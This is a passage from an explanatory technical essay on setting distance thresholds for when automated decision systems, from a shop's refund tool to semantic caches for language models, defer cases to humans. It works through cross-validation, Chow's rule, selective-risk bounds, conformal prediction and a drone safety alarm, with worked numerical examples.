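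1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
2. Find the distance from the new location to its nearest training point.
3. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Compute the same index for every training point, using its nearest training point in a different fold.
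5. Set the threshold at the value that 95% of these training indices fall below.

Step 4 assigns each training point the distance at which cross-validation tested it. The measured error comes from predictions at those distances, so there is no reason to expect it to hold at greater distances. *waywiser* (2023) describes a later version of the rule that replaces the 95% point with the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. If the middle half of the training indices runs from 0.10 to 0.30, this threshold is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60.

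Meyer and Pebesma tested the 95% rule on 972 simulated maps of Europe. On average, the true error inside the area of applicability differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002. In one example with 50 training points and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The dissimilarity index correlated with the size of the true error at 0.71. Disagreement among the trees in the random forest, a common measure of confidence, showed a different pattern from the errors.

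Their most useful result for a distance gate comes from a second example, in which 500 training points form 50 tight clusters of ten. They tested the same kind of model in two ways.

| What the test held out | Error in the test | True error inside the resulting area | Size of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.021 | 0.024 | smaller |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 | considerably larger |

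Both error estimates were roughly correct for their own areas. Holding out random points measured how well the model predicts close to existing samples. Almost every point had a near-identical neighbour in another fold, so the threshold was low enough to keep predictions close to the samples. The reported error becomes misleading if a designer mixes the two methods. For example, if a designer reported the 0.021 from random points but used the threshold from whole clusters, the true error would be about twice the reported one. A refund system with many duplicates can honestly report its leave-one-out error if it acts only on near-copies.

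These simulations favour distance as a test because the climate features completely determined the value on the map. Meyer and Pebesma expect dissimilarity to be less closely related to error where the features predict the answer poorly, as would happen if clerks often disagreed.

### How much to exclude

Strict exclusion can make a system look worse than it is. If half of next month's requests will be routine complaints about kettles, a test that removes all similar complaints measures performance on less familiar requests than the system will actually receive. Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues argued against strict exclusion in mapping in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). Other simulations favour exclusion. In *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), tests that separated training and test locations consistently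 gave more accurate estimates than random splits, which were too optimistic.

Excluding the most similar cases can change the measured error rate, and the right amount to exclude depends on how far new cases will lie from past ones. Suppose the system gets 2% of requests wrong when the nearest past case is within a distance of 0.1, and 12% wrong when it is farther away. In a leave-one-out test, 80% of past requests have another past case within 0.1, so the measured error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. Only 50% of incoming requests have a past case that close, so the true error is 7%. A test that removes every past case within 0.1 of the test request gives about 12%. The designer should exclude just enough cases that half the test requests still have a past case within 0.1.

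Carles Milà and colleagues turned this idea into nearest-neighbour distance matching in 2022. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a leave-one-out test that also removes some of the other samples, until the distances from test points to their nearest training points have the same distribution as the distances from the places on the map to their nearest samples. The method needs only the distances for the new places, not the right answers. A refund system with a distance gate already computes these distances for every incoming request, so the shop could take them from its records.

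The original method needs a separate model for every test point. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a faster version that tries many ways of grouping the samples into folds and keeps the one with the best match. They measure the mismatch by

W = ∫ |G\*(r) − G(r)| dr,

where G\*(r) is the share of test points with a training point within distance r, and G(r) is the same share for the places to be predicted. If every test case had its nearest neighbour at 0.1 and every incoming case had one at 0.3, W would be 0.2. A perfect match gives 0. With 4,000 tightly clustered samples, the new version cut the computation from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

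Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the methods on simulated maps of the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 sample locations in patterns ranging from regular to strongly clustered. Random folds gave reliable estimates when the samples were randomly spread but overly optimistic ones when they were clustered. Folds made of separate regions usually gave estimates that were too pessimistic. Distance matching was reasonably accurate for every pattern, and differences in W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far off the estimates were. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W explained only 28%, and the matched estimate was too optimistic for strongly clustered samples. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that differences in features may also matter, since their method matches only geographic distances. Zaytar and colleagues matched distances between embeddings instead and found that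 this doesn't always give accurate estimates either.

Matching also fails when new cases lie farther from past cases than past cases lie from one another, because no choice of folds can reproduce those distances. In that situation, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting predictions to the area of applicability. For a refund system, that means deferring to a human on requests that are too far from past ones.

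They also say that a random sample of the real target is better than any form of cross-validation. Mapmakers often can't get one because they would have to send people to remote places. A shop can get one fairly cheaply by picking 200 incoming requests at random, having clerks decide them without seeing the system's answers, and comparing the two. If the system gets 10 of them wrong, its error rate is 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. The sample has the right mix of familiar and unfamiliar requests and needs no exclusion radius, although 200 requests will probably not include very rare ones, such as a request about a burned piano.

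## How should the threshold be set?

Clerks decide a random sample of requests without seeing the system's answers, which lets the shop estimate its error rate. If the shop keeps those requests out of the case base, it can also use them as a calibration set to choose τ. A threshold that achieves one aim can badly miss another, so the right calculation depends on what the shop wants to control: the number of familiar requests that go to a clerk, the combined cost of mistakes and deferrals, or the error rate on the requests that the system handles alone.

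### Rules of thumb and percentiles

The quickest method is to use a fixed formula, such as Chernova and Veloso's, which sets the threshold at three times the average nearest-neighbour distance. Copying a threshold from another system rarely works, since thresholds varied widely in the spam study.

A percentile cutoff adjusts to the scale of the distances. The shop sorts the distances of 1,000 familiar requests from smallest to largest and sets τ at the 950th, so the system accepts 95% of those requests. Sun and colleagues set their threshold this way. The method takes little work because it needs no examples of unfamiliar cases and no right answers.

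A cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar cases controls only how many of those cases go to a human. If the system would have decided all of 1,000 familiar requests correctly, the clerk still handles 50 of them unnecessarily. If it gets 20% wrong at every distance, it still gets 20% of the accepted ones wrong. The share of unfamiliar cases it accepts depends on which ones arrive. Sun and colleagues tested their method with a 95% cutoff on networks trained on CIFAR-10. It accepted between 2% and 23% of the images from each of five clearly different collections, and 39% of those from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images.

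Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested a percentile cutoff on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated images with heavy artificial noise, and set τ so that the nearest-neighbour test would reject 1% of such images. They then ran the test on other images of the same targets. The table gives the range over four networks.

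| Images | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise (as in training) | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real radar | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |

Without the noise, the networks were still 91% to 99% accurate overall, yet the test rejected about half or more of the images. It rejected fewer of the real images, although the networks made more mistakes on them. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the test is a poor stand-in for accuracy. Among the real images, however, all four networks were more accurate on those the test accepted than on those it rejected, so the distance carried some information about errors. The 1% cutoff used that information poorly because it was not chosen with errors in mind.

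### The cost of mistakes and deferrals

A shop that can put a price on its mistakes can work out when acting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the copied decision is right. If a wrong decision costs $200 and a clerk's time costs $5, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200 and deferring costs $5. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × 200 < 5,

so p must exceed 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. This is Chow's rule in terms of costs. In general, the system should act if p is greater than 1 minus the cost of deferral divided by the cost of an error. The $5 assumes that the clerk is always right, and deferral costs more if she isn't.

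*Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. For example, if the cost of a wrong decision doubles to $400, the limit on p rises to 0.9875.

The estimate of p doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), deferring is 0.2 times as bad as making an error, so the system acts whenever p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Near 0.8, a small error in the estimate can change the decision, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody in practice knows the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires. It can be just as hard to determine how bad a deferral or an error is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*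 (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of deciding how bad it is for an autopilot to hand a car back to its driver.

A distance gate has to convert distance into p to use Chow's rule. The designer runs the system on the calibration set, records each case's distance and whether the decision was wrong, and fits a curve to the results. Here are invented figures for 1,000 requests.

| Distance | Requests | Wrong | Error rate | Fitted error rate |
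|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Over 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The raw error rate drops from the second row to the third, probably by chance. Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls, merges the two rows into one with 8 mistakes in 400. With a limit of 2.5%, the shop sets τ = 0.3. The system would then make 12 mistakes on these requests and defer 200 times, at a total cost of $3,400.

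At τ = 0.4, the system would make 17 mistakes among 900 accepted requests, an error rate of 1.9%. This is still under 2.5%, but the total cost would rise to $3,900. The 100 extra requests have an error rate of 5%, but the many easy requests keep the average low. The shop should therefore compare its limit with the error rate at the threshold rather than the average below it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does the equivalent for language models that can abandon a line of reasoning. It uses isotonic regression to estimate the chance of a right answer at the point of giving up, with a separate fit for each threshold.

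The fitted curve gives the same p to all cases at the same distance, such as a routine kettle at 0.08 and the opened headphones at 0.08, which two clerks had decided differently. A designer can reduce this problem by fitting p to both distance and agreement among the neighbours. If errors hardly increase with distance, as in some of the image experiments, the curve is nearly flat and the system will either act on almost all cases or defer almost all of them.

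### Guarantees on accepted-case error

The true error rate may be 3% when the fitted estimate is 2%, because the calibration set is a sample. A shop that has promised its customers a low error rate needs a reliable upper bound on the true rate.

Suppose the shop has fixed τ, and the system acts on 300 calibration requests and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were b, the chance of such a run would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when b is about 1.0%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. With some mistakes in the sample, the bound b is the solution of

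Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where m is the number of accepted cases, the sum runs from j = 0 to the number of mistakes, C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, here 5%. Two mistakes in 300 give a bound of about 2.1%.

The calculation fails if the shop tries 50 thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, because one may look good by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally among the 50 attempts, leaving 0.1% for each. With the same 300 correct decisions, solving (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.001 gives a bound of about 2.3%, more than twice the original.

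Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce this penalty by trying fewer thresholds. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts the calibration cases by a confidence score and starts with a threshold in the middle. It then tries a looser threshold if the error bound is below the target and a stricter one if not, halving the range each time. With 500 calibration cases this takes nine steps, so the correction divides the 5% by nine. The bound for 300 decisions, all correct, is then 1.7%.

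The algorithm was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 6.5%. About 5,000 images were used to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ set at only 0.1%.

| Target error | Error on accepted new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

The score here was the highest class probability, but the method makes no assumptions about the score, so a designer could use distance instead. If distance ranks mistakes badly, coverage falls because the algorithm has to defer many more cases to reach 1%, and it may not reach 1% at all.

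*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. If the target error rate is 2%, for example, the hypothesis is that the error rate among accepted cases is above 2%. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few mistakes if the error rate were exactly 2%, and a small p-value certifies the threshold. A designer who can guess in advance which thresholds are safest doesn't need to correct for testing several. The program tests them from strictest to most permissive, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one it can't certify.

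| τ | Accepted requests | Wrong | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 1 | 0.017 | certified |
| 0.2 | 450 | 3 | 0.020 | certified |
| 0.3 | 550 | 6 | 0.077 | failed, so stop |
| 0.4 | 600 | 11 | – | not tested |

The shop adopts τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the observed error rate is only 1.1%, but a system with a true rate above 2% could too easily make only six mistakes in 550. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or less for each, and none of them would have passed.

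This procedure can fail at the start, because strict thresholds accept few cases. If the first threshold accepted only 100 requests, the p-value would be 0.13 even if every decision were right, and the program would stop with nothing certified. The designer should start with a threshold that accepts enough cases, and should choose it without looking at which decisions were wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that divides the 5% among several starting points.

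Their method can set two limits at once, which suits a gate with separate tests for unfamiliarity and ambiguity. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the system had to reject at most 5% of familiar images and, for the rest, give a list of classes that included the right one at least 99% of the time. It met both limits at once in about 90% of trials, which was the intended rate, and it rejected more than 99% of a set of ImageNet pictures. However, those pictures were easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10, and the calibration set was large, with 8,000 images.

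### How many calibration cases are enough?

A shop needs more cases to rule out rarer errors. The table shows how many accepted calibration cases are needed for a 95% upper bound at each error rate, when the threshold is fixed in advance.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes | Cases needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
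| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At 50% coverage, the calibration set has to be twice as large, because only accepted cases count. These sizes are also bare minimums. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 300 decisions right in a row. With 2,000 accepted cases, it could make up to 12 mistakes and still pass, and would have about a 79% chance of doing so.

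A small calibration set also makes the threshold unstable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends estimating this instability by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the calibration set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the threshold for each. If τ ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 across these samples, the shop needs more data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds an exact guarantee to a percentile cutoff. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a formula that, for distances, becomes

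conformal p-value = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as d) / (n + 1),

where d is the distance of the new case and n is the number of calibration cases. Suppose the shop has 199 calibration requests and only 5 of them lie at least as far from the case base as the new one. The p-value is 6/200 = 0.03. If the shop defers whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, this request goes to the clerk.

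If the new request is exchangeable with the other 199, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The rule defers the request only if its distance is among the ten largest, so the chance of deferral is 10/200, or 5%.

If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, the system will therefore defer the new case with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee limits needless deferrals, but not wrong decisions or the number of unfamiliar cases that the system fails to defer. Even a distance based on the alphabetical order of customers' surnames would satisfy it. The p-value is also different from the p in Chow's rule, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that the copied decision has a 3% chance of being right.

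Even the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected. With 199 calibration requests, roughly one shop in ten would defer more than 7% of its familiar requests. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" calibration set can make the results systematically invalid for whoever has it. They developed a stricter version whose limits hold for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but it can be worse at catching unfamiliar cases.

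The same kind of reasoning can limit mistakes if the designer chooses the right quantity. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which limits the average of any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Accepted-case error doesn't qualify, because it can fall when τ rises. The share of all requests that the system both accepts and gets wrong does qualify, since accepting more requests can never reduce it. The shop takes the largest τ for which

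(mistakes among accepted calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, the threshold can allow nine mistakes. But if the system accepts only half of all requests, a mistake rate of 1% across all requests is a rate of 2% among the accepted ones.

### A warning system for drones

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a system that limits missed dangers instead of needless deferrals. It reverses the distance gate: the stored cases are moments when a drone became unsafe, and the system raises an alarm when the drone comes close to one of them. It works as follows:

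1. A person watches the drone fly, usually in simulation, and stops any flight that looks unsafe.
2. The system stores the drone's state at each of the N stops.
3. For each stored state, it finds the distance to the nearest other stored state, and sorts these N distances.
4. The alarm radius is the k-th smallest distance, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the miss rate that the user will tolerate.
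5. In flight, the alarm sounds if the current state is within this radius of any stored state.

With 25 stops and ε = 20%, k is 21. The smallest miss rate the user can ask for is 1/(N + 1), or 3.8% with 25 stops.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the system needs no separate calibration set, which matters when there are only 25 examples of failure. The full conformal method would add the new state to the store and recompute every distance. Adding a state can shorten the distances from stored states to their nearest neighbours but never lengthen them, so a radius computed without the new state is never too small.

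The guarantee is that at most a fraction ε of the flights the person would have stopped go without an alarm. It assumes that new flights come from the same conditions as the training flights, and it holds on average over possible sets of training flights. It doesn't limit false alarms, so these depend on the choice of distance. Feldman and colleagues compared three scores in a simulation with obstacles that the drone's controller didn't know about. All three kept the miss rate within the guarantee. The best score subtracted the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one. A score that used only the distance to safe states, as a distance gate does, gave many false alarms because new flights often started far from any recorded one.

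They also tested the system on a drone that steers by camera through a gate. One author watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. Using 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, the system kept the average miss rate below ε with every method they tried for turning images into numbers. Two simple statistical methods gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same small dataset.

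The acceptable miss rate can be calculated from a target for the overall failure rate. In another experiment, the observer had stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe, and the target was for at most 5% of all flights to become unsafe without an alarm. The system could therefore miss at most 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%, of the unsafe flights. When an alarm was due, the drone switched to a backup controller that steered it towards a recorded safe flight. In 30 flights with a real drone, it avoided some of the behaviour that the observer had stopped, such as flying through a ladder. These flights can't confirm that the system met the 5% target, because even 30 flights without a failure would only have put the failure rate below 9.5%.

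### One threshold or several

A guarantee on the average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose the system acts on 950 requests about phone covers with 5 mistakes, and on 50 about musical instruments with 5 mistakes. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate for instruments is 10%. The shop could calibrate a separate threshold for each product category, but each would need its own calibration cases. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% in each of ten categories takes at least 2,990 accepted requests in total.

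With very small groups, the two kinds of guarantee lead to opposite results. If the calibration set contains four piano requests, all decided correctly, the upper bound on the error rate is 53%, so a shop that requires a low error rate will send every piano request to the clerk. The conformal p-value of a new piano request, calculated from the same four, can't be lower than 1/5. A shop that defers only when the p-value is 0.05 or lower will therefore never defer a piano request, even the one about the burned piano. Requests in a small group should go to a human until there are enough calibration cases, or the group should share a threshold with a similar one.

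The people who labelled the cases can also differ. Feldman and colleagues suggest building an alarm region from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it covers. If each region covers enough of them, the designer can pool the data. Otherwise, the two people probably disagree about what is unsafe, and an alarm that sounds in either region will satisfy both.

Differences in stakes are easier to handle, because the shop can keep a single curve of error against distance and change only the highest acceptable error rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a deferral cost that varies from case to case, and a varying error cost works the same way. If a mistake costs the price of the item and a deferral costs $5, the highest acceptable error rate is 25% for a $20 item, 2.5% for a $200 item and 0.25% for a $2,000 item. With the fitted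 error rates above, the system would act on every $20 request, use τ = 0.3 for $200 requests and defer every $2,000 request. This assumes expensive requests are no harder than cheap ones at the same distance, which the shop should check.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. That assumption fails at the refund desk every January, when people return gifts someone else bought. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that systems that can decline to answer become overconfident as new data diverge from their training data. Its tests included cancer images from a different hospital.

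Feldman and colleagues measured the effect on their alarm by changing how often the drone started on each side of a room, and so which pillars it tended to hit. With ε at 5%, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of starting positions, as long as the training flights included collisions on both sides. When they included only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions on the other became more common. The theoretical limit on the damage is

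miss rate ≤ ε + (N / (N + 1)) (2D − D²),

where D, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of unsafe states has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. If 10% of failures are of a new kind, D is at most 0.1, and with N = 25 the limit rises from 5% to 23%.

A gate can also cause the shift. When Feldman and colleagues programmed the drone to stay out of the alarm region, the collision rate fell only from 52% to 32%, because the drone began hitting the corners of obstacles, where it had no stored failures. When they instead left the controller alone until an alarm was due and then switched to the backup, the rate fell to 14%. Similarly, every new case that a refund system stores can shorten the distances to later requests. The shop should recompute the calibration distances whenever the case base grows, or it will compare new distances with outdated ones.

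A shop can watch for shifts by comparing recent inputs with calibration inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* recommends using statistical tests for this, then giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Combining the conformal p-values of a month's requests into a single test is risky because p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Bates and colleagues calculate that Fisher's test, a standard method for combining p-values, will give false alarms about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases.

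*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) prepares thresholds in advance for decision systems based on language models, one for each known set of conditions. For the shop, these might be ordinary weeks and January. Inputs that match none of these conditions get a stricter threshold, as do all inputs after a drift alarm. The score estimates the risk of error from several signals rather than measuring distance. *SHIFT-JEV* uses half of each calibration set to fit this score and propose thresholds, and the other half to test them from strict to permissive, as in *Learn then Test*. If no threshold passes, the system declines to answer at all. The certificates cover only the conditions in the calibration data. For unforeseen shifts, *SHIFT-JEV* reports only how often the error exceeded the limit in experiments.

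Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change in the right answers. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a kettle returned on day 20 is as close to past refunds as ever, but copying them is now wrong. To recalibrate after such a change, the shop needs new decisions from clerks. These must include a random sample of the requests that the system would have accepted, because the deferred requests alone give no information about errors below the threshold. A sample of 59 accepted requests without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5% again.

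## Do these gates work for language-model systems?

A language model can decide a refund request without any past cases, because it can read the complaint and the shop's policy and write a decision. Many systems built on language models use past cases anyway, in one of three forms:

- stored answers, which the system reuses when a similar question arrives;
- retrieved examples, which the system adds to the prompt (the text the model receives) to guide a new answer;
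- logs of actions that people approved or rejected, which show how often the model was right about comparable cases.

Systems that reuse stored answers gate on distance, but retrieving examples does not by itself create a gate, because the model will answer however distant the examples are. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes adding a gate in drug manufacturing, where an agent would use past production faults to classify the severity of a new one. If the type of fault is rare in the agent's experience, a person would have to confirm the classification, even if the step normally counts as low-risk. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

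A system can also gate retrieval. *KGCache* (2026) describes reusing the facts retrieved for an earlier question if the new question is similar enough. The method needed a stricter similarity limit for one set of questions than for another (0.95 instead of 0.90), and accuracy then stayed within 1.2 percentage points of a system without reuse. A poor match does less harm here than with a stored answer, because the model still reads and answers the new question.

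### Semantic caches

A semantic cache is the closest match to a distance gate. It stores questions with a language model's answers, and compares the embedding of each new question with those of the stored questions. If the nearest stored question is similar enough, the cache returns the answer to that question. Otherwise it passes the new question to the model and stores the answer. Caches usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, so a minimum similarity of 0.98 is the same as a maximum distance of 0.02.

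Reusing an answer is meant to save time and money, since it can be up to 100 times faster than generating one. The gate therefore defers to the model rather than to a person. An unnecessary deferral adds little time or expense, but nobody checks the answer, whether it is reused or newly generated.

Most caches use one fixed threshold for all questions. This works badly because questions that need different answers can lie closer together than questions that need the same answer. "Can I return a kettle after 20 days?" and "Can I return a kettle after 40 days?" differ only in the number, but under a 30-day policy the first answer is yes and the second is no. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings near each other, and these two questions are about the same thing. "My kettle is not quite three weeks old, will you take it back?" has the same answer as the first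 question but shares few of its words, so it may lie farther away.

Suppose the 40-day question has a similarity of 0.97 to the 20-day question, and the reworded one has a similarity of 0.90. Any threshold loose enough to accept the reworded question will also accept the 40-day one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), which is mainly about attackers who plant answers in a cache, makes this argument more generally. It also points out that similarity compares only the questions, not the stored answer. If the cache holds "the Matterhorn" as the tallest mountain in the Alps, a customer who asks exactly the same question will get the wrong answer even though the distance is zero.

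In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap on 45,000 classification prompts, such as "Is this review friendly?" followed by a film review. The average similarity was almost the same for matches with the right answer (0.84) and matches with the wrong one (0.85). The best threshold ranged from 0.71 to 1.0 across stored questions. These averages probably overstate the overlap, because the system collected data only when it called the model, which it did mainly in uncertain cases.

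### A threshold for each stored question

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, learns a separate threshold for each stored question while it runs. The user sets a maximum error rate δ, and the cache handles each new question as follows:

1. It finds the nearest stored question and the similarity s between the two.
2. It looks up that stored question's record. This lists earlier questions that had the same nearest neighbour, with their similarities and whether the stored answer matched the model's new answer.
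3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the record and reads off p, the probability that the stored answer is right at similarity s.
4. It calls the model with probability 1 − δ/(1 − p), or never if this is negative. Otherwise it returns the stored answer.
5. If it called the model, it adds the result to the record. If the two answers differ, it also stores the new question and answer.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))),

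where t is the similarity at which the stored answer has an even chance of being right, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises.

With δ = 2% and p = 0.9, the probability of calling the model is 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8. The cache returns the stored answer in the other 20% of cases, and 10% of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 2%. Once p reaches 0.98, the cache always reuses the answer. Most records are short, so vCache uses a cautious estimate of p that rises as evidence accumulates.

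The random choice keeps the average error within the limit, but it also accepts some very poor matches. At p = 0.5, the cache returns the stored answer 4% of the time, even though that answer is as likely to be wrong as right. That may be acceptable for a search engine. A shop that used the same rule to pay refunds would occasionally pay one with the same even chance of being wrong, which Chow's rule would not allow when mistakes are expensive.

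The guarantee assumes that all questions come independently from the same source and that the S-shaped curve is correct for every stored question. Schroeder and colleagues checked the shape on pooled data and on the two stored questions with the longest records, which had 42 and 33 entries. Both curves looked right, but they did not check the thousands of shorter records individually.

### How vCache compares with a fixed threshold

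Schroeder and colleagues compared several rules on 60,000 prompts, made by having a language model paraphrase 3,500 real questions to chatbots up to 23 times each. They report errors as a share of all prompts, including those that went to the model. The last column below shows the accepted-case error, which is that share divided by coverage.

| Rule | Setting | Coverage | Errors, all prompts | Accepted-case error |
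|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | similarity 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| One fixed threshold | similarity 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| One learned threshold for all questions | δ = 3% | 26% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| vCache | δ = 2% | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| vCache | δ = 5% | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Separate curves, no caution about short records | none | 68% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

vCache made half as many mistakes as the fixed threshold at just over 50% coverage. The gain comes from treating each stored question separately, since a single learned threshold did worse than a fixed one.

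The bottom row shows that caution reduces the number of prompts the cache answers. Without it, the cache answered 68% of prompts with about the same error rate that vCache had at 54%, but the user had no way to choose the error rate. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) introduces a successor, Surplus, that shares evidence among paraphrases instead of learning about each stored question alone. It reused 40% more answers than vCache when the prompts arrived in random order. It was also the only method in the comparison to stay within the error limit in all 15 tests.

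A fixed threshold also gets worse as the cache fills. More new questions have a stored neighbour with similarity above the threshold, so both coverage and errors rise. On 150,000 web searches, even a threshold of 0.99 had reached an error rate of 1.7% by the end. vCache's error rate levelled off while its coverage kept growing.

Caching can save substantial time. Schroeder and colleagues ran 45,000 classification prompts through Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model. The run took 240 minutes without a cache and 170 minutes with vCache at δ = 2%, when the cache answered 35.5% of the prompts.

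A language model can also check whether the stored answer fits the new question. Running this check before every reply adds a model call to many requests, which defeats much of the purpose of a cache. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) runs the check in the background instead. Its reported gains assume that the check is always correct, because the test used the known correct labels instead of a model's verdicts.

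### Agreement with the model and outdated answers

vCache counts a stored answer as right if it matches what the model would say now. If the model is wrong both times, the cache records a success. This matters most for questions that the model often gets wrong. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, on questions that chain several facts together. It was right on 63% of those that took two steps of reasoning, 31% of those that took three and 19% of those that took four. A cache that always agreed with this model would be wrong just as often.

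Stored answers can also go out of date. Once vCache's confidence estimate is high enough for it to reuse an answer every time, it stops collecting comparisons at that similarity and cannot detect that the facts have changed. Other systems keep a running score for each stored item, adding a point when it works and removing one when it fails. Zhou and colleagues show that weighting successes and failures equally can be far too lenient. If a change in the facts raises an item's failure rate from 5% to 25%, the item still succeeds three times as often as it fails, so its score keeps rising.

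The proposed remedy is to weight failures by how much more likely they are after such a change. In this example, one failure should cancel about seven successes. The score then rises by an average of 0.95 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.6 per use while the item is sound, and falls by 7 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 1.0 per use once it is outdated. In a test with edited facts, about half of 156 outdated items were still in use at the end when successes and failures counted equally, compared with 2% under the weighted score.

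### Clinicians' verdicts as precedents

Using people's verdicts on past decisions avoids the problem of a model agreeing with its own mistakes. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used such verdicts to choose which of a language model's decisions clinicians should check. The decisions concerned lines of therapy, the successive stages of a cancer patient's treatment. A change of drugs may start a new line or continue the current one, and doctors often don't record which they intended.

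The study covered 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose treatments changed 780 times in total. Clinicians had already classified every change for an earlier study. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the same changes using the records and written rules. Its classifications differed from the clinicians' for 56 of the changes.

The method, evidence-calibrated selection, estimates the model's chance of error from verdicts on comparable changes. It sorts changes into groups according to whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated, and splits a group further if a detail such as a long gap in treatment affects the verdicts. If clinicians have judged n changes in a group and called a of them new lines, the estimated rate of new lines is

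r = (a + 1) / (n + 2).

When the model calls a change a new line, its initial chance of error is 1 − r. When it says that the current line continues, the chance is r. The method then takes account of how often clinicians have overturned the same call in that group:

chance of error = (calls overturned + 4 × initial chance) / (calls checked + 4).

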